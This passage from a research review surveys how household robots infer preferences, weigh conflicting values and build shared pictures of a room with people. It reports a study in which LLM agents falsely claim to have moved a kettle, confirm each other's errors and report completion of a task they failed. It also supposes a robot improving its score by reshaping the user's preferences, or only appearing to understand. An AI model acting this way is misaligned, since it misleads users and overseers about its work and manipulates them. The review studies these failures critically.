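- *Questions* can go straight to the missing detail, but they interrupt her, and she may not have an answer ready.

### Learning from demonstrations

A robot that puts the mugs in the wrong place may have misunderstood what the person prefers, or understood but planned badly. Xu and colleagues built a benchmark, Preference-based Planning (PbP), to distinguish these two failures. Its 290 preferences consist of 75 about the details of a single action, such as filling a cup halfway, 135 mostly about where things go, and 80 about the order of tasks, such as cleaning after cooking. The main results cover placement and order.

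In each of 5,000 test cases, a model receives three recorded episodes from a simulated home and then a vague instruction in a new room. The recordings have no labels and show more than one regularity, so the model must work out which one matters now. Xu and colleagues write the problem in two steps:

$$\hat{S} = \arg\max_S P(S \mid C, I, E), \qquad \hat{A} = \arg\max_A P(A \mid I, \hat{S}, E).$$

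The model first searches for the most probable preference $S$, given the demonstrations $C$, the instruction $I$ and the current surroundings $E$. It then searches for the best sequence of actions $A$ for that preference.

Some models received video from the demonstrator's viewpoint, while others received a written log of every action and an exact description of the scene, so they didn't have to interpret video. Xu and colleagues scored each plan by the number of steps they would have to insert, delete or replace to match the reference plan. Reference plans averaged 15.8 steps for placement and 35.9 for order. The table gives the average number of edits for three of the models.

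| Model and input | Preference about | Demonstrations only | Model first states the preference | True preference supplied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, text | placement | 6.07 | 2.41 | 0.14 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, video | placement | 8.72 | 4.28 | 0.16 |
| EILEV, video | placement | 12.88 | 12.89 | 11.18 |
| GPT-5.5, text | order | 21.92 | 12.48 | 9.77 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, video | order | 24.51 | 12.57 | 10.24 |
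| EILEV, video | order | 33.10 | 33.03 | 26.57 |

When given the person's true preference, the strongest models planned placement tasks almost perfectly, so their difficulty was in finding the preference. In ordering tasks, GPT-5.5 needed 12.48 edits when it worked from its own guess and would still have needed 9.77 with the true preference, so most of its error came from planning. Xu and colleagues conclude that models fail largely at finding preferences, which fits their placement results better than their ordering results.

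Asking a model to write down the preference before planning roughly halved the stronger models' error, but EILEV, a model built for first-person video, gained almost nothing. The comparison slightly overstates the benefit of writing, because the prompt for planning from demonstrations alone never mentioned preferences. When Xu and colleagues told models to consider the preference silently and output only the plan, the results already improved substantially. Writing the preference down helped further, especially with order. A written preference could also help the person, who could read "wash fruit before eating" and reply that she only meant berries, though the study didn't test this.

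With the demonstrations, GPT-5.5 correctly named 92% of the person's preferences about where things go. Without them, it still named 82%, because common sense suggests plausible places for food. Its accuracy on the order of steps fell from 78% to 19%, because it is hard to tell from general knowledge about kitchens whether a particular person wipes the worktop before or after putting the shopping away.

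Gemini, which had to work from video, correctly identified only 63% of placement preferences and 52% of ordering preferences. Its accuracy on ordering was higher, at 68%, when the demonstration and the test took place in the same room, which suggests that it had partly learned details of the room instead of the person's preference. A household robot also has to work from camera images, so these figures are a better guide to how well such a robot could do than those of models that read a perfect log.

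No people took part in the benchmark. Software chose a preference from the list and a rule-based planner acted it out, so the simulated resident never gets tired or changes her mind. Some of the preferences are deliberately odd. In one case the resident puts fruit on the bed, and a small model that had partly learned the rule put a pencil there too. Every regularity the benchmark scores is a preference by design, so it can't show whether a model distinguishes preferences from habits. A robot could score perfectly and still copy a habit, such as leaving the frying pan in the sink, as if it were a preference.

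Planning for the single most probable preference is also risky when some mistakes are worse than others. Suppose a robot thinks there is a 70% chance that its user doesn't mind her wine glasses going in the dishwasher. Washing them by hand carries a penalty of 1 point for the extra time. Using the dishwasher carries no penalty if she doesn't mind and 20 points if she does. The expected penalty is 6 points for the dishwasher and 1 for washing by hand, so the robot should wash by hand even though she probably wouldn't mind the dishwasher. If it could ask her first, it would wash by hand only 30% of the time, for an expected penalty of 0.3 points. Asking is therefore worthwhile if the question bothers her by less than 0.7 points.

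### Asking fewer and better questions

*From Strangers to Assistants* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) presents FAMER, a system that decides what to ask the user. In a simulated home, it has to prepare a snack or lay a table without being told which items the user wants. In this report's terms, it is mostly looking for an unstated goal, but it does so by learning the user's tastes, which carry over from one day to the next.

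FAMER runs on GPT-4o, a general-purpose model from OpenAI. After each reply from the user, it records which items she has confirmed. It then estimates her tastes from the conversation, its past actions and the items she wanted before. It drops any action that isn't useful for an item she has confirmed or is likely to want. For example, it ignores candles and toothbrushes if she is unlikely to want either.

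Before asking a question, FAMER reviews what it has learned and what is still uncertain. If it has inferred that the person wants something sweet but doesn't know what texture they want, it asks whether they would like a cupcake, which they can answer in a word. It also stores where useful items are, such as juice in the fridge, so it doesn't have to search for them again.

GPT-4o simulates the user too. In the snack task, the user has five attributes, including thirst and a sweet tooth, each set to one of three levels. GPT-4o picks two or four of ten possible items to suit those attributes. It is prompted to hint at the items ("something sweet and crunchy") instead of naming them, and to confirm correct guesses unless the agent lists too many at once. The simulated user becomes progressively less willing to talk over the three episodes.

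An agent earns $1/N$ for each of the $N$ items the user wants and loses $1/(2N)$ for each wrong one. FAMER scored the maximum of 1.0 in nearly every episode and took fewer steps than the three systems Wang and colleagues compared it with. CoELA, the only one of the three that could talk to the user, came second. In one episode the user asked for something "crunchy or refreshing", meaning crisps and juice, and CoELA brought an apple. It eventually delivered all four items and two wrong ones, which is worth 0.75 under this rule.

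Wang and colleagues tested FAMER with individual parts removed. Without its memory for locations, it scored just as well but took longer. Its performance fell significantly when they removed either the inference of desires or the review before each question.

The scoring rule is lenient. If an item has probability $q$ of being wanted, putting it on the table is worth on average

$$\frac{q}{N} - \frac{1-q}{2N} = \frac{3q-1}{2N},$$

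which is positive whenever $q$ is above one third. In the harder table-laying task, where the user wants four of eight items, an agent with enough time could put out all eight and score 0.5. A person with an allergy would want a much stricter rule.

The simulated user probably also makes the task easier. The same model writes the hints and interprets them, so it is likely to associate "refreshing" with the same drinks both times. Real users also forget, joke, and ask for things they don't want. FAMER's results therefore support its way of choosing questions, but they don't show that it would score near-perfectly in people's homes.

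### Corrections, and showing what the robot has learned

*In situ bidirectional human-robot value alignment* (Yuan, Gao and colleagues, 2022) had each participant command three robot scouts in a game. The scouts had to find a safe path across an unknown map of 20 by 20 tiles, and on the way they could save time, investigate suspicious devices, explore, or collect gold. Before the game, the participant was given percentages for how much each of these four aims mattered, which the scouts didn't see.

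In each round when the scouts asked for guidance, each scout proposed a move and the participant accepted or rejected it. The scouts then revised their estimate of the percentages and acted on the new estimate. Each scout could propose only one move per round, so the participant could not steer them by rejecting moves until the right one came up.

The scouts interpreted each answer in two ways. First, they assumed that a proposal the participant accepted probably fit her priorities better than one she rejected. Second, they allowed for the fact that a participant who knows the scouts are learning may also choose her answers to teach them. They therefore considered what else she could have answered, and gave extra weight to percentages that would make her actual reply the most helpful one. Three proposals allow eight combinations of yes and no, so the scouts can learn a good deal from the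 combination she chooses.

The same reasoning would work in a kitchen. Suppose a robot starts out giving equal probability to speed and thoroughness as the person's priority. It proposes a quick wipe of the worktop and a thorough scrub of every shelf, and she accepts the wipe but rejects the scrub. If that reply is twice as likely from someone who cares about speed as from someone who cares about thoroughness, the robot should now be 67% confident that she cares about speed. If she is choosing her answers to teach the robot, the reply might be nine times as likely, and the robot should be 90% confident. A robot that assumes she is teaching when she is only half listening will become too confident about her priority.

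With each set of proposals, the scouts also showed the participant their current estimate of her priorities and explained how the proposed moves followed from it. They left out what she had already seen and stressed what had changed. Yuan and colleagues wanted three things to converge: what she valued, what the scouts estimated she valued, and what she thought they had estimated. If she was wrong about their estimate, she wouldn't know which mistakes to correct.

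Yuan and colleagues randomly assigned each participant one of three kinds of explanation. They measured how close the scouts' estimates came to the true percentages, how well participants thought the scouts had understood them, and how much participants trusted the system. They report that the scouts inferred the priorities during play and made their estimates understandable to participants. Some explanations that improved the interaction did not make people feel better understood.

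This is better evidence about people than results from simulated users, but it comes from a game in which nobody shared a room with a machine. The experimenters also gave participants their priorities as a list of percentages, and people don't have such a list in the kitchen.

### When one value conflicts with another

A robot can know someone's values and still have to choose between them. *Robot Values* (Han, Kim and Jo, 2026) describes a robot that finds water spilled in a hallway and a woman crying against the wall. It could dry the floor so nobody slips, or try to comfort her.

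The benchmark contains 8,707 such scenes and 59,612 candidate actions, about seven per scene. Language models wrote the scenes, using details of real survey respondents from 64 countries for variety. For each action, a model also wrote how each person in the scene would react and named the value the action served. Software drew a picture of each scene from the robot's viewpoint, and one of the researchers looked through all the pictures that passed automatic checks.

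Han and colleagues showed the scenes to ten vision-language models used in robotics and asked for the most appropriate action. They ranked the values by treating each choice as a win for the chosen action's value over the value of each other action. The models tended to favour safety and actions that accommodate people's routines, and gave privacy less weight than either. The benchmark doesn't record what real householders would choose, so it can't show that this default is wrong. But earlier studies have found that privacy matters to people who might live with a robot, so the weight a robot gives it shouldn't depend on the model's default.

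In the more worrying test, the models were told which value to put first. When that value matched their usual choice, they chose a suitable action 65% to 80% of the time. When it conflicted with their usual choice, they did so only 13% to 25% of the time, or about 20% on average.

Choosing at random would have succeeded in about 20% of the conflicting cases, so the models did no better than chance even with the instruction. A model that ignored the instruction and repeated its usual choice would have scored close to zero on these cases. The models therefore did sometimes change their choice, but often to another wrong action. This was only partly because they failed to recognise which value an action served. When they did recognise it, they still chose correctly only 16% to 29% of the time.

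The weakness may be easy to reduce. After Han and colleagues trained one of the smallest models on part of the benchmark, its success in conflicting cases rose from 18% to 78%. But the training and test scenes came from the same process, and the model's accuracy on a separate set of questions about values rose only from 48% to 53.5%. The models whose names state a size are small, with 2 to 8 billion parameters, so the results are weak evidence about the largest models.

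Choosing an action from a list is also much easier than acting without one. Whoever wrote the list has already noticed that there is a decision to make, thought of the options and checked that the robot can carry them out. A robot tidying a kitchen must notice for itself that the papers on the table are medical letters. It might then turn them over without reading them, but its camera may already have recorded the first page.

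### When people in the household disagree

All the methods above look for one set of wishes. If two people share the kitchen, a robot that learns from demonstrations may see the spice jars go into the cupboard in the morning and back onto the worktop at night. It could conclude that the jars belong in different places at different times of day, when the two people actually disagree about where they belong. The robot must keep track of who did what to detect the disagreement.

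It then has to decide whose wishes count. It can't simply add up how much each person cares, because choices reveal what each prefers but not whether one person's annoyance is worse than the other's. Voting has a problem of its own. Suppose three housemates rank the places for mugs as follows:

- Ana prefers the shelf, then the rack, then the worktop.
- Ben prefers the rack, then the worktop, then the shelf.
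- Cleo prefers the worktop, then the shelf, then the rack.

Two of the three people prefer the mugs on the shelf to the rack, two prefer the rack to the worktop, and two prefer the worktop to the shelf. A robot that moved the mugs whenever a majority preferred another place would keep moving them forever.

The housemates would do better to agree on a procedure and tell the robot. For example, whoever cooks could decide about the worktop that day. They can take turns over preferences, but two of them should not be able to outvote a third on precautions for her nut allergy or on whether the robot may read her letters.

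The person who bought the robot may not be the one who lives with it. In one scenario that Hegemann and colleagues used, a medical care robot enforces health goals set by its purchaser against the will of the person it looks after. Learning the purchaser's wishes more accurately would not help the person being cared for. Han and colleagues come close to addressing this problem by recording whether each person in a scene would support or oppose each action. However, they then reduce these reactions to one value per action, so their test covers which value the robot should put first but not whose values should take priority.

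### Do people have preferences before the robot arrives?

A more basic objection is that the person may have no settled preference for the robot to infer. Kuehn, La Delfa and colleagues (2025) argue in *Humans Co-exist, So Must Embodied Artificial Agents* that people and machines shape an interaction together as it happens. Robot developers, by contrast, usually define a problem, optimise a solution and deploy it. The resulting robot is "stagnant", because its abilities are fixed when training ends, and "generic", because those abilities come from data about people in general.

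One of their examples is the paper record card on a hospital bed. Doctors took information from the card's handwriting and wear as well as from the words written on it. Nobody had planned this use, and the doctors might not have mentioned it if a designer had asked them beforehand what they wanted from a card. Similarly, someone may have no view about where the mugs should go until she sees where the robot puts them. Xu and colleagues cite psychological research indicating that people often construct a preference as they choose.

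If robots don't adapt, Kuehn and colleagues expect people to do it for them, until kitchens everywhere suit the robot. They propose instead that a robot should keep up interactions in which it and the person change each other and both benefit in the long run. In simplified form, the benefit condition is that after some time $T$,

$$Q(t \mid \text{with the robot}) \ge Q(t \mid \text{without it}) \quad \text{for all } t > T,$$

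where $Q$ is the quality of life in that household, as judged by the person and also from the robot's side.

Some wishes do form along the way, but others exist before the robot arrives, such as the rule about the teapot. Even when she hasn't decided where the mugs should go, the robot must put them somewhere this morning, so it has to guess. It can keep revising that guess as her wishes change.

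That reply is incomplete because the robot helps cause the changes in her preferences. If it puts the mugs in the cupboard for a year, she will probably start to reach for the cupboard. A robot judged only by how well its actions match her current preferences could improve its score by changing those preferences. As a safeguard, the robot could keep its arrangements easy to undo and occasionally ask whether she still wants them. It could also compare her present wishes with those she had at the start, and ask whether she is content with how they have changed.

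The test that Kuehn and colleagues propose needs a similar safeguard. It relies on her judgement after she has lived with the robot, when the robot may already have shaped that judgement. It also sets no limit on $T$, so a robot could make her life worse for years and still pass. Nobody can observe how the same household would have fared without the robot. Their argument about how to design robots has no experiment behind it, but it shows that a robot must keep learning her preferences.

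### Feeling understood and being understood

People can't see what a robot has inferred, so researchers often ask them whether they feel it shares their values. Hegemann and colleagues developed the Perceived Value Alignment Scale to measure this. They collected 1,429 questions from earlier questionnaires, cut them to 274, and asked seven experts which were relevant. This left 106 statements, which 601 people in Britain and the United States completed after watching or reading about one of six AI systems, including a household robot. The researchers analysed 518 of these responses after removing careless ones.

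The answers fell into two groups. *Value understanding* covers statements such as "[this system/agent] can put itself in my shoes". *Value manifestation* is about what the system did, with statements such as "[this system/agent] led me away from what I wanted". The final scale has eight statements about understanding, $U_i$, and five about manifestation, $M_i$, each answered from 1 to 5. All five about manifestation are negative, so the scoring reverses them:

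$$\text{score} = \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{1}{8}\sum_{i=1}^{8} U_i + \frac{1}{5}\sum_{i=1}^{5} (6 - M_i)\right).$$

Suppose one robot puts everything where she wants it but says nothing, and scores 2 for understanding and 4.5 for manifestation. Another talks sympathetically but puts everything in the wrong place, and scores 4.5 for understanding and 2 for manifestation. Both have an overall score of 3.25, although only the first tidied the kitchen properly. Hegemann and colleagues recommend reporting the two parts separately for this sort of reason.

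In a further test, people watched a self-driving car make either a careful or a risky left turn. The careful car scored about 0.8 standard deviations higher on manifestation, but only about 0.24 higher on understanding. The scale therefore responds to differences in behaviour. However, most of the evidence comes from people who watched or read about a system, rather than people who had one working in their own kitchen.

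The way a robot talks can change these impressions even if what it understands stays the same. In *If They Disagree, Will You Conform?* (Pusceddu, Abbo and colleagues, 2025), 17 people each sat at a desk between two Furhat robots, which are mechanical heads with projected faces. Participants chose words to describe pictures, heard the robots' choices, and could then change their own. Each robot also described three other pictures from a script. One robot linked its pictures to human experience, remarking for instance how wonderful it is to have someone taking care of you, while the other mentioned only visual features, such as pastel colours.

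Participants saw the first robot as more value-aware, although neither robot understood values and the impression came from a few scripted sentences. They looked at the first robot more and rated it as more loyal, but didn't clearly follow its choices more often than the other robot's. When both robots disagreed with them, participants changed their answer in about a quarter of trials. The sample was small and came from a single university building, but the robots were physically present.

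Conversely, a robot may hand-wash the teapot every evening while she is out, and she may never learn that it knows her rule. Training robots to score higher on the scale would not help that robot and might reward the sympathetic talker. Hegemann and colleagues warn that such training could teach a system to appear understanding, and advise pairing the scale with measures of behaviour that don't depend on the user's impression. For "tidy the kitchen", a researcher could ask her beforehand where twenty objects belong and which ones the robot must never move, then check where the robot put them.

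## What each partner believes about the surroundings

A robot can know exactly how someone likes her tea and still make mistakes because its beliefs about the kitchen are false. It may add milk that went sour yesterday, or set the pot down where the tray used to be.

A person and a robot have a *shared picture of the situation* when their common ground is true and covers whatever matters to their next steps. If they are making tea, for example, it doesn't have to include what is in the spice drawer.

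### Four ways to get the situation wrong

A shared picture can fail because of any of these errors:

- *A partner has not seen something.* The person puts a carton of oat milk in the fridge while the robot is in the hall. The robot has no information about the carton, so it tells a guest who can't drink cow's milk that there is nothing for him.
- *A partner has seen something wrongly.* The robot's camera picks up a jar of white crystals, and its vision system labels them as sugar. They are salt.
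- *A belief has expired.* At three o'clock the robot correctly records the teapot on the tray. The guest moves it to the windowsill, and ten minutes later the robot reaches for the tray.
- *A partner is wrong about what the other believes.* The robot sees the guest move the teapot and assumes that the person saw it too, but she had her back turned. The robot says nothing, and she carries a tray with no teapot to the table.

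People make all of these mistakes as well. For example, she may assume that the robot heard the guest ask for lemon.

These errors can look the same to an observer, but they need different remedies. If the robot has never looked in the fridge, it should open the door and look. If it has mistaken salt for sugar, looking again from the same spot will probably give the same answer, so it needs a different kind of evidence, such as the label on the jar. If its belief is out of date, it should check again. The robot can't directly observe what the person believes, so it has to ask her or estimate it from where she was looking and what she has been told.

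A robot can allow for its observations going out of date by becoming less confident in them as time passes. Suppose there is a 2% chance each minute that someone moves the teapot on a busy afternoon. A robot that saw the teapot half an hour ago should be only about 55% sure that nobody has moved it since, because $0.98^{30} \approx 0.55$. It can stay almost certain of where the fridge is, because nobody moves the fridge.

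### Rooms, furniture, objects and names

A robot needs a way to store all this. In *Embodied Multi-Agent Coordination by Aligning World Models Through Dialogue*, Dongre and Hakkani-Tür (2026) give each of their simulated household agents a *world graph*, a tree that links the house to its rooms, each room to its furniture, and each piece of furniture to the objects in or on it. Entries can have a state, such as clean, filled or switched on. One branch might run from the house to the kitchen, then to the counter, then to a filled kettle.

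The graph grows as the agent explores. It doesn't include a room until the agent visits it, or a cup in a closed cupboard until the agent sees inside. At each planning step, a language model receives the graph as text, along with the instruction and a record of the agent's actions so far.

In such a graph, an unseen object is missing, a misidentified object has the wrong label, and an outdated belief leaves an object attached to the wrong piece of furniture. The graph cannot represent a mistake about what the partner believes, because that would need a second graph of the kitchen as the robot thinks the person pictures it.

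The robot also has to link what people say to entries in the graph. If the person asks for "the green cup", the robot can search for entries of the type "cup", keep the green ones and, if only one remains, pass its identifier, such as "cup_3", to the part of the system that moves the arm. Programmers often call such an identifier a *handle*.

The robot can fail to make this link in several ways. The search finds nothing if the cup is in a dishwasher that the robot hasn't opened, or if the graph doesn't store colours. It may find two green cups even when the person's words were clear from her point of view, because the second cup is behind the kettle, where only the robot can see it. The robot then has to work out which cup she can see. The same cup may also appear twice in the graph if the robot saw it first on the counter and later on the rack, and stored it as two cups.

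The most awkward case is when the robot's search finds exactly one cup, but the wrong one. A person may ask for the green cup, meaning a teal one that the vision system has labelled blue, when the only cup labelled green is a lime one at the back of the shelf. Because the search returns a single match, the robot has no sign that it should ask which cup the person meant.

Many simulations avoid these problems by giving every object a unique name that all the agents use. An agent that says "cabinet.145" avoids the ambiguity of "the cabinet", so success in such a simulation is weak evidence that a robot would have found the right cup.

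### Telling the person what matters to her plan

If a robot read out its whole graph, its partner would soon stop listening. *GOMA* (Ying, Jha and colleagues, 2024) proposes a method called Goal-Oriented Mental Alignment for choosing what to say. The robot compares its own beliefs with what it thinks the person believes, and mentions a difference only if learning about it would change what one of them does next.

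The robot keeps its own beliefs about each object, a set of guesses about the person's beliefs, and a probability for each goal she might have. At every step it picks a possible state of the room that fits its own beliefs, works out what she would observe in that state, and updates its guesses about her beliefs. A planner then predicts what she would do under each guess, and what she would do if she also learned some fact the robot is confident about.

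Let $\pi_H$ be the probabilities of her next actions as things stand, and $\pi_H^{+n}$ the probabilities once she has learned fact $n$. The value of telling her is

$$R(\text{share } n) = \mathrm{KL}\left(\pi_H^{+n} \,\|\, \pi_H\right) - C,$$

where $C$ is the cost of speaking. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one set of probabilities is from another and is zero when they are identical. To decide whether to ask her something, the robot makes the same calculation for its own plan, using what she may know. Staying silent is worth zero. The robot picks the most valuable option, and GPT-4 puts it into words.

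Suppose she needs the teapot and is equally likely to open the left or the right cupboard. The robot knows the teapot is in the right cupboard. Once the robot tells her, she will certainly open that one, so the divergence is $\ln(1/0.5) \approx 0.69$. If $C$ is 0.2, telling her is worth 0.49, and the robot speaks. If she already has a 95% chance of opening the right cupboard, the divergence is only about 0.05, and the robot stays quiet. It also doesn't mention the cake forks, because her plan for making tea doesn't depend on them.

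The formula measures how much a fact would change her actions, but not how much the change matters. Suppose she has a 90% chance of picking up a hot mug by the handle and a 10% chance of grabbing the side. A warning would make her certain to take the handle, but the divergence is only about 0.11. This is below the penalty for speaking, so the robot would stay silent and leave her with a 10% risk of a burn.

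GOMA also counts a belief as knowledge if the robot is confident in it, even if it is false. A robot that is sure the salt is sugar would tell her that the sugar is where the salt is. Once the robot has spoken, it assumes that she has taken in the message, so if the kettle drowns out the words, the robot will be wrong about what she believes. Clark and Brennan's account of conversation would require some evidence that she had taken it in, such as a nod.

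Ying and colleagues first tested GOMA with a program playing the person. In their version of the cooking game Overcooked, the partners work in separate rooms and can't see each other's progress, and cooked food goes cold if the rest of the dish is late. The robot can report its own progress or ask about its partner's. With GOMA, the pair took 46.76 steps on average, about 31% fewer than one cook working alone. Ying and colleagues report this as a 44.61% speedup, which they calculate by dividing the lone cook's steps by the pair's and subtracting one. Some of the saving came from having a second cook.

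The total cost is a better test of the communication because it counts messages and a penalty for cold food as well as steps. It was 58.06 with GOMA and 65.05 when the partners were silent. Talking by a simple rule was worse than silence, with a cost of 72.0 when the robot reported every completed part of the job and regularly asked how the other cook was doing.

The second test used 25 scenes in VirtualHome, a household simulator, with jobs such as setting a table or loading a dishwasher. GOMA took 20.08 steps on average, a speedup of 55.8%. CoELA, the talking agent that came second to FAMER in the snack task, made about three remarks per scene, all about its own search. After a request for help finding a fork, for example, it said it had found one but didn't mention the things its partner was still looking for. Another robot, which shared random facts that its partner didn't know, did slightly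 better than a silent one because a few of its remarks happened to be useful.

Twelve people then did the VirtualHome tasks through a website. Each completed one trial alone and one with each of four assistants, for 60 trials in total. GOMA again gave the greatest speedup at the lowest cost. The robot that shared random facts no longer did better than a silent one, because people stopped paying attention to it. GOMA and CoELA inferred goals in the same way, but participants felt that GOMA understood their goal and CoELA didn't, because GOMA told them things that were useful for that goal.

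Ying and colleagues ran their tests in the VirtualHome simulator, where every object had its own number, and not on a physical robot. Their results therefore support the method for choosing what to say, but only for a robot that already perceives the room well.

### When two AI agents talk

GOMA used a language model only to word its messages. In a May 2026 study, Dongre and Hakkani-Tür used language models to choose the content as well. They took PARTNR, a set of simulated household tasks, and added a text channel between two AI agents, a four-legged robot and a humanoid. Only the humanoid could clean, fill, pour or switch things on. The agents started in different rooms with separate world graphs, and neither could read the other's. The simulator carried out their chosen movements reliably, so failures came from planning and coordination rather than from errors in movement. Each task had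 a limit of 10,000 simulator steps.

In theory, such a channel should help a great deal. If two agents truthfully share everything they observe, they can plan like a single agent with all of their observations, which is a much easier problem.

To find out whether talking brought the agents' pictures of the house together, Dongre and Hakkani-Tür measured how much those pictures overlapped. *Observation convergence* is the number of things both agents have seen, divided by the number that at least one has seen:

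$$OC = \frac{|V_0 \cap V_1|}{|V_0 \cup V_1|}.$$

*Belief convergence* uses the same formula but adds to each agent's set whatever its partner has mentioned to it. The alignment gap, the paper's term for belief convergence minus observation convergence, shows what the messages contributed.

Suppose the robot has seen a kettle, a teapot, a tray and some sugar, while the humanoid has seen the same kettle and teapot, plus some milk and a lemon. They have both seen two of the six things, so observation convergence is $2/6 \approx 0.33$. The robot then tells the humanoid about the tray. Belief convergence is now $3/6 = 0.5$, of which about 0.17 comes from the message.

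If the message also mentions honey, a strainer, a cake stand and biscuits, which neither agent has seen, the humanoid's set grows by four items. Belief convergence falls to $3/10 = 0.3$. The message's contribution falls to about −0.03 because the unseen items lower convergence by more than the news about the tray raises it.

The table gives the main results when both agents ran on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. "Conflict" is how often the agents chose the same action on the same object when both were making a new plan.

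| Communication | Tasks completed | Conflict | Messages per task | Observation convergence | Contribution of messages | Contribution without unseen things |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71% | 94% | 0 | 0.92 | 0 | 0 |
| Each message uses up a turn | 53% | 2% | 3.8 | 0.67 | −0.15 | +0.19 |
| Messages are free | 41% | 22% | 13.4 | 0.65 | −0.05 | +0.06 |

Talking almost eliminated conflict between Sonnet agents when each message used up a turn, but the agents completed fewer tasks. Making messages free didn't help, and neither did prompting the agents to talk more. Messages that used up a turn also reduced conflict by 60 percentage points for Claude 3.5 Haiku and 41 for Mistral Large, while task success fell by 37 and 5 points. The exact sizes are uncertain because the paper says the Sonnet results come from 100 tasks in one place and 80 in another, and the success rates don't correspond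 to a whole number of tasks out of either total.

Reducing conflict between agents doesn't always help them make progress. An agent that waits for its partner's next update never duplicates work, but it also gets nothing done while it waits. Two agents that both search for the kettle without communicating waste some effort, but one may find it after the other has missed it.

Dongre and Hakkani-Tür blame the drop in success on what the agents said. When messages used up a turn, 337 of the 511 references to things in the house, or 66%, were to things that neither agent had observed. Only 59, or 12%, were to things that the speaker had seen and the listener hadn't. The proportions were similar when messages didn't use up a turn.

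One task shows how much damage this can do. The agents had to move a kettle, a lamp and a backpack to the entryway, then put all three on a chair in the dining room. At the start, the robot falsely announced that it had already moved the kettle. The humanoid couldn't find the kettle but confirmed that this part of the task was complete. When the robot then admitted that it didn't know where the kettle was, the humanoid contradicted it and repeated that the kettle had already been moved. They failed to find the lamp, skipped the backpack, and finished by reporting that they had put the kettle on the chair. They had met none of the task's conditions, whereas silent agents met 83% of them.

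Messages could also help. In another task, the agents had to put a toy pineapple next to some toy food and then move both to the kitchen shelves. When the agents couldn't talk, they met a third of the task's conditions. When they could, the robot told the humanoid exactly where it had put the pineapple, and they met all the conditions.

The 66% includes references to things named in the instruction that the agents hadn't yet found, so it isn't a rate of false statements. An agent that said it would look for the lamp would add to the figure without saying anything untrue. A program counted the references by searching for handles such as "counter_68". In a sample of 60 messages, it found 73% of the references that a language model could identify when messages used up a turn, but only 15% when messages were free, because the agents then tended to write "the lamp" instead. The figures for free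 messages therefore miss most references.

When an agent mentions an object it hasn't seen, the overlap measures add it to the listener's set but not the speaker's. If the robot in the tea example really believed the honey, strainer, cake stand and biscuits were there, adding them to its set too would raise the overlap from 0.3 to 0.7, even though they might not exist. The measures also ignore where the agents think objects are, so two agents that have both seen the kettle count as agreeing about it even if one remembers it in the kitchen and the other in the hall. The measures can therefore detect that an agent hasn't seen something, but they miss most wrong or outdated beliefs.

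All three language models date from 2024 and are several generations old, and no human took part in the study. It shows that talking can make agents look coordinated while false beliefs spread between them, but it doesn't show how often this would happen with current models. A person who had just looked in the entryway would probably not have confirmed that the kettle was there, but a person upstairs might well have believed a robot that said it had finished.

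### Noticing, understanding and predicting

A researcher can read an AI agent's graph directly, but has to find out what a person believes indirectly. Much of the work on this problem uses *situation awareness*, which the engineer Mica Endsley defined in 1988. It has three levels: perceiving what is around you, comprehending what it means, and projecting what will happen next.

*Scientific Measurement of Situation Awareness in Operational Testing* (2023) illustrates the levels with an air traffic controller, who has to notice the aircraft in her airspace, understand where they are relative to each other, and predict whether any will come too close. Each instruction she gives moves an aircraft, so she has to check its position and go through the levels again. Someone making tea with a robot goes through the same cycle. She notices that the robot has picked up the kettle, understands that it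 is about to fill the pot, and predicts that its arm will swing across the counter. If she notices the kettle but doesn't predict the arm's movement, she may leave her hand in the way.

Endsley's best-known test is the Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique, or SAGAT. The researcher freezes a simulation at a random moment, asks the person questions about all three levels, and compares the answers with the simulator's record. In a simulated kitchen, the questions might be where the teapot is, whether the kettle is hot enough for tea, and what the robot will do next. *Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT)* explains that freezing the task avoids relying on people's memories afterwards, when they may forget, fill in gaps or overgeneralise. Participants can't prepare for the questions because the timing is random.

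SAGAT's interruptions might change how people behave, though Endsley's *Measurement of Situation Awareness in Dynamic Systems* reports two studies that found they were not intrusive. *Measuring Situation Awareness* (2026), a review of 14 earlier reviews, found that SAGAT had the most extensive evidence of validity among 38 measures, but also found concerns about its practicality. It is hard to use with a real robot because a physical task, such as pouring from a kettle, can't be frozen partway through. The questions may also give people hints about what to watch during the rest of the task.

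SAGAT measures one person's awareness, but a researcher could extend it to measure what a person and a robot both understand about their surroundings by also answering the same questions from the robot's stored model. Suppose the person and the robot each answer four of five questions correctly. If they missed different questions, they were both right about only three. Asking the person a sixth question, such as "Does the robot know that the milk has run out?", would test whether she has a false belief about what the robot believes.

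*Antecedents and outcome of situation awareness* (2026), an analysis of 87 studies, found a moderate positive association between situation awareness and task performance. Awareness does not guarantee good performance, however. For example, someone may know exactly where the robot's arm is going and still move her hand away too slowly.

### How much an operator needs to know

Keeping track of everything a robot does would be exhausting and often pointless. For *A Framework for Dynamic Situational Awareness in Human Robot Teams* (2025), Senaratne, Tian and colleagues interviewed 16 people who regularly worked with robots, for about 90 minutes each. The participants had used robots for jobs such as searching mock disaster sites, picking apples, inspecting mines, making aircraft parts and practising surgery on a simulator. One of the researchers was Kulić, whose account of alignment in robot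 teams also stresses that conditions change during a job.

All 16 agreed that both the amount they needed to know and the amount they actually knew changed during a job. They needed to know more when the surroundings were difficult, the job was dangerous or they had several robots to look after. They usually needed to know less when a robot could work reliably by itself. But when the robot could also change its own level of autonomy, they had to notice any change and decide whether they agreed with it.

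Senaratne and colleagues identify five kinds of gap between what an operator needs to know and what she knows.

| Gap | What it means | Example from the interviews |
|---|---|---|
| Late awareness | The operator is slow to realise that the robot needs help | A robot waited for new sandpaper because the operator was busy and hadn't noticed the alert |
| Lost awareness | The operator never realises that the robot needs help | Operators failed to steer robots away from terrain they would struggle to escape |
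| Inaccurate awareness | The operator misreads what is happening | Operators forced a slow robot up a rocky slope, and it rolled over and broke the drone on its back |
| Incomplete awareness | The operator has only part of the information | An operator couldn't tell why a drone had flown backwards until he looked at the scan afterwards |
| Excess awareness | The operator keeps track of more than she needs to | No specific example |

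Delayed and faulty actions were the most common results, each reported by 11 participants. Some of the errors match those in the kitchen. One operator sent a robot back to a door he remembered as open, but it had since been closed. He had relied on his memory instead of checking the robot's scan of the area. Another saw that a robot had stopped moving and thought it had broken down, when it was only planning. His mistake was at Endsley's second level, comprehension, so a better view of the robot would not have helped.

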